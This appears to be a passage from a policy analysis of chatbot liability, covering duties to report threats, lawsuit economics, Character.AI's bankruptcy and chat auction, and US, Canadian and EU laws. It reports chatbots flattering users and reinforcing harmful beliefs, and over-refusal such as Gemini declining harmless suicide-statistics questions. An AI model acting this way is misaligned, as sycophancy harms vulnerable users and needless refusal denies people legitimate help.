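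A survey of nearly 3,000 therapists, published by Daniel Givelber and colleagues in 1984, also gives some reason for doubt, because it found little evidence that Tarasoff had made therapists turn dangerous patients away. Patients may still have stayed away on their own, which the survey could not measure. So there is weak evidence that these laws increased homicides and no good evidence that they reduced them.

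The finding would apply to chatbots only if talking to one makes people less likely to be violent, as therapy may, and nobody has shown that it does. If the plaintiffs are right about what ChatGPT told some users, talking to it may have made those users more likely to be violent.

### Whether people would confide less

People seem to tell machines things they hide from other people. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, 239 people were interviewed by an animated character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* uses this candour as an argument against liability. Some people find crisis lines too intense for a passing thought and cannot get therapy, it argues, and a chatbot lets them talk without burdening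 anyone.

Under a duty to report, these users would learn that a person may be reading after all. The best experiment on how that affects candour comes from medicine. In 1997 Carol Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian teenagers. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 47% said they would be willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health, against 39% when the doctor did not mention it. The share who said they would go back to the doctor was 72% after an absolute promise, 62% after a promise with exceptions and 53% after no promise.

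These teenagers were imagining what they would do, and the questions were about doctors rather than chatbots. Still, an honest statement of the limits of confidentiality reduced their trust somewhat, but less than silence did. Users might likewise confide more in a chatbot if its provider said exactly which threats it would report than if the policy was vague and a few arrests were well publicised.

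The harm from lost candour depends on who stops talking. If a man planning a murder goes quiet, the police lose a warning, and he may move to a model on his own computer, where no company sees the chat. People who were only venting would lose very little. The greatest harm would be to suicidal users, because there are so many of them. If 1% of the 1.5 million in the earlier calculation stopped confiding in the chatbot, that would be 15,000 people a week, some of whom have nobody else to tell. That harm would outweigh the benefit of catching a few more of the 100 attackers, unless the chatbot was making the suicidal users worse.

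Liability could make both users and chatbots say less about suicide. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* predicts that a California law requiring chatbots to have a suicide-prevention protocol will make them recite a crisis line's number at any hint of distress, or end the conversation. This is only a prediction, and a company can do much better than recite a number. But if every flagged chat could become evidence against the company, its cheapest response would be to keep such chats as short as possible, which would teach users not to mention suicide again.

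## What lawsuits cost providers, and whether they change the business

A provider that cut off every distressing conversation would avoid some lawsuits but lose money, because people who confide in a chatbot have a reason to come back. Supporters of liability expect the cost of lawsuits to exceed that income and lead providers to make their chatbots safer. Sceptics think a rich provider will simply pay, or make its chatbot so cautious that it stops helping people.

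### How disclosures earn money

In March 2026 OpenAI said it was earning about $2 billion a month and had more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million of them subscribers. With only about one user in 18 paying, the company gains a lot from anything that persuades free users to subscribe. Someone who has spent months telling ChatGPT about a divorce has a reason to pay for it and to stay, since a rival's chatbot would start without that history.

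Advertising earns money from users who don't pay. When OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, it said it would match them to the topic of the conversation and, with the user's permission, to past chats and ads the user had responded to. Advertisers would see totals, such as the number of clicks, but not the chats. OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users under 18 or next to chats about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics.

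Under those rules, OpenAI earns nothing from advertising during a conversation about suicide, but it can show the same person an ad when they come back the next day to plan a holiday. OpenAI also sets the rules itself and can change them unless a law stops it. As of March, the advertising test was bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year, less than half of 1% of OpenAI's revenue.

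Chats are also valuable as training data. Long, emotional exchanges probably help teach a model to handle similar ones, though no provider has published what they are worth.

Companion apps depend most directly on what users disclose, because they sell a relationship. They earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The industry grew quickly while families were suing its best-known company.

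The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the wish for more users had affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests of a flattering GPT-4o update had found that people who used it were more likely to come back each day. Staff who tried the update thought it was too eager to please, but the company released it in April 2025 anyway. Plaintiffs need this kind of internal warning, although the update came out after Adam Raine's death.

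The first big lawsuit did not remove the pressure on OpenAI to grow. In October, two months after Raine's parents sued, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer new version was not connecting with users, and he set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Learned Hand's rule

Judges and economists have a formula for when a precaution is worth taking. It comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour while the man responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). An owner who doesn't take the precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand concluded that somebody should have been aboard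 during working hours.

For a chatbot, the benefit of a precaution is how much it reduces the expected loss. Suppose a provider with a billion users could hire 500 more reviewers for $50 million a year, or five cents per user. American agencies use figures close to $10 million per death when they weigh safety rules. At $10 million per death, the provider should hire the reviewers if they would prevent more than five deaths a year.

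Jurors rarely see the formula. Judges usually ask them instead what a reasonable company would have done. But the formula helps predict what companies will do, because a company that has to pay for harm it could have prevented should buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The prediction has a serious weakness, because a company will count only the harm it has to pay for. If the police visit a harmless user because of a bad referral, the provider pays almost nothing, since American law protects most reports made in good faith. If a suicidal user stops confiding in the chatbot and dies, the family will probably never know that a better conversation might have helped, and can't sue over it. A provider also receives nothing when its chatbot talks somebody out of suicide. Liability for missed threats and harmful replies can therefore make a company too quick to report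 people and too quick to end conversations, even if every verdict against it is correct.

### What claims would cost per user

To illustrate the scale with invented figures, suppose a general chatbot with 1 billion users pays 100 claims a year at $10 million each, and a companion app with 20 million users pays ten. The app pays five times as many claims per user, on the assumption that its users are younger and more attached to it.

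| | General chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | 20 million |
| Paid claims a year | 100 | 10 |
| Total cost a year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Cost per user | $1 | $5 |
| Yearly revenue per user at a comparable company | about $16 (OpenAI, consumers only) | about $3 (Character.AI, at its peak) |

The revenue figures are approximate. OpenAI's $2 billion a month comes to about $27 a year per weekly user, or about $16 without business customers, which OpenAI said accounted for more than 40% of the total. Character.AI's revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, and the app had about 20 million monthly users.

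The general chatbot could pay every claim with about 6% of its consumer revenue, or by raising its subscription price by about $1.50 a month. The companion app would owe more than its entire revenue. Even if its users were no more likely to sue than ChatGPT's, it would pay two claims a year, or $1 per user, almost a third of what it earns per user. Its low income per user is as much of a problem as its higher rate of claims.

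The result for the large provider depends heavily on the number of claims. At the world's average suicide rate, about 90,000 of a billion users would die by suicide each year, so 100 paid claims would cover about one suicide in 900. If families won compensation for one in 100, the cost would rise to $9 per user, more than half of OpenAI's consumer revenue per user. How strictly courts treat causation could therefore matter more to the business than the size of any single award.

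The $10 million figure is probably high for a settlement. The US government paid $127.5 million to settle 40 claims over the FBI's missed tip about the Parkland gunman, an average of about $3.2 million, without admitting fault. The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube in March awarded one young woman $6 million, including punitive damages. A jury that believed an executive had knowingly put image ahead of safety, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, could award far more.

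### Companies too poor to pay

A company can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does less to deter a poor one. Suppose a companion app has a design with a 10% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and a $10 million fix would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 million, five times the cost of the fix, so Hand's rule requires the fix. But if the company has only $50 million, its owners' expected loss is 10% of that, or $5 million. That is less than the fix costs, so they expect to save money by taking the risk. They would want the fix only if the company had more than $100 million to lose.

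A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem". The problem is worse for chatbots because small developers can build a companion app cheaply on another company's model. If lawsuits make the large providers more careful about intimate conversations, some users will move to companies that have nothing for a family to collect. Suing a wealthier partner, as Garcia did with Google, helps only when the developer has one.

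### Suits, settlements and insurance so far

By 4 September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. The total is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT harms people, because well over half of the suits concern the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Thirty of those were filed that week and seven earlier. British Columbia and eight American states have since sued OpenAI.

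If OpenAI settled all 37 Tumbler Ridge suits at the Parkland average, it would pay about $118 million, less than two days of its revenue at the rate it reported in March. The estimate is rough because some plaintiffs lost a child and others were in the building but unhurt.

Little is known about what the settlements cost, because Character Technologies and Google did not disclose what they paid Garcia and several other families. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a settlement with the family of anyone who died. Copyright claims have cost providers much more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, equal to 150 of the $10 million claims in the example.

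Insurers have been limiting their coverage of AI. Since January 2026, standard forms from Verisk, which drafts the wording that many American insurers use, have let them exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own AI exclusions. These exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that put a chatbot on their website.

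The large providers, by contrast, cannot find insurers willing to sell them enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that the company had discussed setting aside investors' money for claims. Cover of $300 million would pay for 30 claims of $10 million each.

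A rich company without insurance pays its own claims, so it has a stronger reason to prevent them. But an insurer that covered chatbots would probably inspect them, charge more for a dangerous design, and make sure that a small company's victims received some compensation. Few chatbot companies now have an insurer with enough at stake to do this.

### Investors and the states

Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them another reason to worry about lawsuits. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause losses too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

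The length of the list is weak evidence of how serious the risks are. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, without proving that it meant to mislead them, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. The warning about insurance also concerns disasters such as a large cyberattack. A few dozen suits by bereaved families would not exceed what the insurance industry can pay.

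OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Within days it learned that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it. New York's subpoena asked for records on advertising, user engagement and retention, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies (Stan (2026), *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). These subjects cover most of the ways providers earn money from what users disclose. OpenAI responded that it already had age prediction and tools for parents, and that it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids" (ABC News (2026), *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms*).

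An inquiry like this could cost OpenAI more than any verdict. If it made investors value the company just 1% lower, the owners would lose $8.5 billion, as much as 850 claims of $10 million each. But investors also pay for growth, so a change that protected vulnerable users but slowed the growth in daily use might cost the owners just as much, which discourages such changes. Which effect is larger will depend on whether investors think the states can impose real limits on the business.

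### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, is the only well-known provider to have failed since the lawsuits began. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to the early investors. Garcia sued two months later, after the company had lost its leading engineers.

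More families sued, and in late 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a step it described as "more conservative than our peers".

Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company added more safeguards in 2026, including pointers to mental-health support for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

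Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In court papers, the company mentioned its high costs first and potential liabilities from litigation second.

Character.AI would have lost money even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from Adams' declaration. From January to August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so those two expenses alone would have caused losses of more than $4 million a month. By August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy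 Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) likewise reports that legal costs were enormous but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

Lawsuits may still have determined when Character.AI failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent heavily, but investors kept funding them. Investors considering Character.AI would have had to allow for an unknown number of future wrongful death claims. Adams said that many employees left because they doubted the company would survive. The restrictions on teenagers probably cost it less, because minors held about one in ten of its American accounts, though they may have used the app more than adults did.

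The company also sought revenue in ways that conflicted with what the families wanted. It introduced advertising in the app in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Both reward a company for keeping people in the app longer, which is what the plaintiffs said had harmed their children.

### The auction of the chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy put its users' conversations up for sale to pay its creditors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included private chats, internet addresses and the internal risk scores that the company had given to flagged users in order to protect them. Some users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

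In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine user data conditions for any buyer of Character.ai. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. Nine days later, the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The company asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret.

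Smirks and Pangs signed a contract to pay $10 million in the sale of Character.AI. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for anything that had happened in them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). Character.AI's privacy promises would lapse when the sale closed. A family that later sued over an old conversation could not collect from the buyer and would have to share what was left of the bankrupt company with its other creditors.

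Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. They said that the company had promised users not to sell their data, and that state law barred it from selling minors' chats in particular. The buyer would have had no duty to honour requests to delete chats, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). Such objections have some basis in American bankruptcy law. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data can sell the data only if the sale complies with the policy, or if a judge approves the sale after finding no sign that it would break other laws. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

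Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of the technology. Character.AI now says that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer, but adults' chats will, so that those users can keep using the app (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The company denies selling the data to a data buyer. The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

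The change on minors came within days of the attorneys general's objection, which probably prompted it. The change can protect only the minors whom Character.AI has identified, so the chats of a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 may still be included in the sale.

Judging by the price, the chats also seem to be worth less than people fear, at least to this buyer. The winning bid is about $1.50 for each American account, and it pays for the brand, the app and the models as well as the conversations. The two sales together would raise a little over $50 million, enough to pay five of the $10 million claims in the earlier example if nobody else were owed anything.

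### Whether the suits made chatbots safer

The argument that lawsuits change the business is that providers changed their products soon after families sued. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and launched them a month later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that September that he was "encouraged" by the company's response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The pattern is more mixed when other product changes are included.

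| Change | Date | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI adds crisis-line messages and tighter limits for minors | October 2024 | Garcia had just sued |
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Users had complained, but no family had sued OpenAI |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued in August, and a federal inquiry had begun |
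| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | November 2025 | More families had sued, and senators had proposed a ban |
| OpenAI loosens its criteria for police referrals | some months before February 2026 | The Tumbler Ridge shooting had not yet happened |
| OpenAI promises Canada a direct line to the police | early March 2026 | Ministers were pressing OpenAI, and the first family sued on 9 March |

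Three of the six changes followed lawsuits closely, and all three protect minors. OpenAI changed how it handles threats of violence before the Tumbler Ridge families sued, so public embarrassment and government pressure better explain that change. The changes for minors also have other possible explanations. In September 2025, OpenAI needed the cooperation of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to restructure itself as a more conventional company, which gave it a strong reason to impress him.

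There is some evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved as well as its settings. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found that an updated GPT-5 gave the replies OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standard, and the figures don't describe ordinary use because it deliberately chose hard cases. In February 2026 it also removed GPT-4o, the model in most of the suits, from ChatGPT. It had tried to replace the model six months earlier, before the Raines sued, but restored it for subscribers within days because they complained.

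Sam Altman wrote that same October that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. He said OpenAI would therefore relax the restrictions. Critics of liability can point to this as good evidence that caution had drawbacks for users, but it is also good evidence that a provider will undo some of its caution when it thinks the danger has passed.

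Lawsuits do not explain all excessive caution, though. In a study published in August 2025, researchers at RAND asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times per chatbot. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, even when the question was a harmless one about statistics. Google was already a defendant in Garcia's suit over Character.AI, but nobody had yet sued it over a death linked to Gemini. Its lawyers may have been anticipating such suits, or its engineers may have found it easier to block the subject than to handle it well.

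Some of the added safeguards also do less than the companies implied when they announced them. ChatGPT's alerts to parents reportedly failed a year after OpenAI introduced parental controls. Character.AI's limits on minors ended their conversations instead of making them safer, and nobody has published what those teenagers did next. If they moved to a smaller app that lawyers don't think is worth suing, the limits may have helped Character.AI more than they helped the teenagers.

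Most of the quickest changes were cheap. A crisis-line message or a parental control costs a provider little revenue, because most adult users never see it. Replacing a model that people had become attached to was expensive, and OpenAI reversed its first attempt. Under Hand's rule, any company would make the cheap changes first, even one that cared only about money. The speed of the early safeguards is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits can also change the features that keep people talking.

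## How laws could protect or limit providers' revenue

Legislators don't have to wait for a verdict to change the features that keep people talking. They can limit how long a child may chat, ban advertising based on what a user has confided, or give injured people a new right to sue. They can also protect a provider's income by capping the damages it has to pay, or by creating a safe harbour that shields it from liability if it meets stated conditions.

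The invented case of Paul and Ruth helps compare these rules because Paul names his target. He tells the chatbot that he will wait for Ruth with a hammer, and the provider closes his account without calling the police.

| Rule | Paul and Ruth | Users' privacy | Provider's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | The provider must tell the police about Paul | Worse, mostly for harmless users | Small direct cost, more if users confide less |
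| Crisis procedure | The chatbot pauses or shows a helpline, and Ruth hears nothing | Little change | Small cost, unless it shortens many chats |
| Individual right to sue | Ruth can enforce the rule herself, if it covers her | Chats become evidence | Depends on the number of claims |
| Strict liability | Ruth need not prove carelessness | Chats become evidence | Largest cost |
| Cap on damages | Ruth recovers only up to the limit | No change | Protected |
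| Safe harbour | Ruth loses if the provider met the conditions | Depends on the conditions | Protected |
| Limits on advertising and training | No help to Ruth | Better | Loses some advertising and training data |

These effects are rough judgements, since few of the rules have been in force for long.

### Crisis procedures in California

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably fits that definition. The law requires platforms to detect, remove and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. In practice the chatbot has to refer the user to a crisis line, and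 the operator has to publish its procedure. From July 2027 the operator must also report the number of referrals to the state each year.

Large providers already did most of what the law requires, so it costs them little. The law does not help Ruth, because Paul has not talked about harming himself.

SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, goes much further for users under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a provider will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is weaker. When a provider finds a credible and imminent threat, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child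 a direct connection to a crisis line. It has to try to notify a parent only once it knows that the child has died or done serious self-harm in connection with the chats. It must then keep the relevant conversations, which could serve as evidence, for at least three years.

If Paul were 16, the provider would also have to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging him to hurt anyone. The provider still would not have to tell Ruth or the police.

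SB 1119 turns many of the plaintiffs' complaints about design into rules. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for only an hour at a time and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory carried between conversations. Providers also have to take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from flattering a child disproportionately, simulating romance or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. A provider that does not determine its users' ages must apply these protections to everyone, which gives it a strong commercial reason to check ages.

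OpenAI supported the bill, saying that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI reports that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a two-hour limit would cost it very little. A companion app whose teenage users talk to it all evening would lose much more.

AB 1988 comes closest to Paul's case. The California Assembly's *AB 1988* (2026) analyzes the 14 April version, under which an operator would have to suspend a user's account if the user made more than one statement within 72 hours showing an intent to harm themselves or others. The suspension would last until a person had reviewed the account. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a pause, triggered by two credible statements, that directs the user to the 988 crisis line. If Paul mentioned the hammer on Monday and again on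 Wednesday, the chatbot would stop answering him.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the pause is a response to chatbots that trap vulnerable people in a feedback loop and reinforce their beliefs. That is a sensible reason to interrupt Paul, but a suicide helpline is an odd place to send him. Neither summary mentions a duty to call the police, so the reviewer would know about Ruth but have no instructions on what to do next, much as was the case for OpenAI's staff with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. AB 1988 had passed the Assembly but not the Senate by early July, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2026) does not list the bill among those decided on 13 August, and it does not appear to have become law.

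Other states have mostly followed SB 243. Washington's HB 2225 requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and respond to talk of self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). The version of Oregon's SB 1546 that Baker Botts analysed in February went further by requiring the chatbot to interrupt the conversation, whatever the user's age.

### Who can sue

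A rule costs a provider more when injured people can enforce it themselves. SB 243 lets a person injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. The fees make it worthwhile for a lawyer to take a case over a small loss, and SB 243 leaves every other kind of claim in place. TechInformed calls the right limited because the person has to show an injury.

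SB 1119 limits its private right to sue to children who suffer actual harm and parents acting for them. According to a release on the California Senate site, families can sue over violations of the bill's rules on crisis referrals, parental notices and default settings, and of its ban on harmful replies. Prosecutors would handle failed audits.

Most states' bills don't give individuals a right to sue. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists ten state bills that had passed at least one chamber by 18 March but were not yet law. In seven of them, only the attorney general could enforce the rules. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, told Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that attorneys general may lack the staff and money to do it. Nine states have sued OpenAI this year, which suggests that some attorneys general are willing. But any penalties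 they win go to the state first, and Ruth could not force her attorney general to take her case.

She could still sue for negligence unless the new law displaced such claims. Families have already sued without a chatbot statute, and NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots. A statutory right helps most with the first step of such a suit, because a plaintiff who can point to a specific rule does not have to persuade a judge that the provider owed her a duty.

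### A duty to report in Canada and Europe

No American state appears to require chatbot providers to report threats of violence to the police. Gluck and Fryc use a code to mark laws that require emergency reports to law enforcement, and none of the 18 bills they listed in March has that code.

After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government considered requiring AI companies to report violent content to the police, but left that duty out of Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which it introduced on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a regulator with the power to issue compliance orders and fines. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but pointed out that it lacks the reporting requirement her province had asked for, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc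 Miller, told her that the government would rather set out companies' responsibility to report in guidelines. A judge deciding whether a provider had been careless could still treat those guidelines as evidence of what a careful provider does.

The bill does address what the chatbot writes. It would require providers to take adequate measures against the risk that their chatbots encourage suicide or serious violence, or use manipulation to build an emotional attachment that cuts the user off from other people. The commentator arcanistzed, in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, objects that the bill does not explain what "adequate" means for chatbots. For social media, the regulator must consider the size of the service and what its operator can afford, but the chatbot sections do not list these factors. A small company that rents its model from a larger one could not retrain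 it and would not know how much filtering was enough. The bill's definition of a chatbot also seems to leave out talking toys, because it covers only websites and applications. The bill does not appear to have become law.

European Union law may already impose a duty to report. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, companies that store information users give them, at the users' request. If a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's "life or safety", it must promptly inform the police or a court and hand over all the relevant information it has. This duty also covers crimes that have not happened but are likely to.

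Paul's chat would easily meet that test, since a hammer attack threatens Ruth's safety even if he does not mean to kill her. A suspicion is a much lower threshold than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk. If Article 18 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI has to report European users whom it could lawfully leave unreported in California. A serious breach of the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $1.4 billion at the revenue OpenAI reported in March.

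It is unsettled whether a chatbot is a hosting service, and no EU court appears to have ruled on it. Users type messages and upload files, and the provider saves them so that users can return to the conversation, which looks like storage at the user's request. A provider would reply that users come for answers and that storage is incidental. The service is more clearly hosting when someone publishes a customised chatbot for others to use. OpenAI reports its European user numbers for ChatGPT's search feature, but the Act treats search engines separately from hosting, so this doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a hosting service.

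The Act does not require companies to look for such crimes. It forbids governments to require general monitoring, and its preamble says the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to find possible offenders. Article 18 therefore has the same weakness as the American law on child abuse material. Ruth might also gain little from it directly, because the Act's right to compensation belongs to people who use the service, and she does not use it.

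### Strict liability

Strict liability would let Ruth sue over the product instead of the reviewer's decision. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive defines it as one, whether it runs on a user's computer or over the internet. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law by that date.

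If Ruth lived in Lyon, she would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the provider was careless. A court could presume the defect if the provider refused to disclose relevant evidence, and could ease her burden if the technology made proof excessively difficult. Paul's crime would not reduce what the provider owed her, because the directive does not let a company reduce its liability when someone else contributed to the harm. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological injury. The 1985 version let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, but the new one does not.

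Providers still have a good argument, because the directive's preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider would compare a chatbot's bad reply to that column. Ruth would answer that she is complaining about software that kept agreeing with a man who was planning an attack, not about one piece of wrong advice. The court would have much the same difficulty separating the software's design from its words as Judge Conway had in Garcia.

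US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and allow federal lawsuits over defective designs, missing warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. Under the bill, Ruth would not have to argue over whether a chatbot is a service, but she would still have to prove a defect and causation. The bill does not appear to have passed. Another Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act from Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would make companies offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

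The strictest proposal is *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with two other advocacy groups for legislators to copy. It would make a provider liable for any injury that its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. That goes beyond ordinary product liability, because the user would not have to show a defect. Ruth is not a user, so this clause would not cover her. She would have to rely on two other clauses, which declare chatbots to be products and give providers a duty to ensure that the use of their chatbots does not cause injury.

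Steven Shavell set out the standard economic argument for strict liability in 1980. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so liability gives it no reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries out. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too, so it will also cut back on the activity. For a chatbot provider, the activity is holding intimate conversations. Cutting back would protect people from harmful conversations, but some people would also lose conversations that help them.

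Strict liability's effect on providers' income depends on how many more claims would succeed. If it tripled the number of claims in the earlier example, the general chatbot's yearly cost per user would rise from $1 to $3, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's consumer revenue per user. The companion app's yearly cost per user would rise from $5 to $15, while its revenue per user is about $3. A small company in that position would close or keep operating without enough money to pay claims, so without compulsory insurance, strict liability might give the least help to victims of the most dangerous products.

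### Limits on advertising and training

EPIC's model bill would also bar providers from selling chat logs or using them to choose or customise advertisements. Providers would need a clear, separate opt-in before training on an adult's conversations, and could not train on a minor's. The groups single out Meta, which uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target advertising.

One of these rules would probably have the perverse effect of stopping providers that show ads from keeping them out of sensitive conversations. It forbids a provider to process a chat log "to determine whether to display an advertisement". OpenAI has promised to keep ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, which it can do only by examining the conversations. Under the bill's wording, a provider could show ads regardless of what a user had just typed, or show none. The drafters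 could fix this by allowing a provider to examine a chat in order to withhold an ad.

The penalties would hurt OpenAI much more than the loss of advertising, which brought in only a tiny share of its revenue in March. Under the model bill, a user could claim $5,000 for each violation of the data rules. If 4.8 million users, about half of 1% of ChatGPT's weekly total, each won a claim for one violation, OpenAI would owe $24 billion, or a year's revenue at the rate it reported. A court might reduce such an award, but a company could not rely on that.

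SB 1119 is more permissive, even for children. It bars providers from selling a child's personal information or using what the child reveals in a chat to target ads. But it allows labelled ads that match the child's age, general location or an interest in a product that the child expressed during the current session. A teenager who asks about running shoes can still see an ad for them.

Limits like these would not have protected Ruth or stopped the provider from examining Paul's chat. The model bill bans profiling, which is the use of a person's data to classify their personality or behaviour, but it exempts the processing of chat logs for user safety. Its exemption for safety training is narrower and covers changes to a model that address risks "to users", so a provider that wanted to use Paul's chat to teach its chatbot to handle threats against other people might need his consent.

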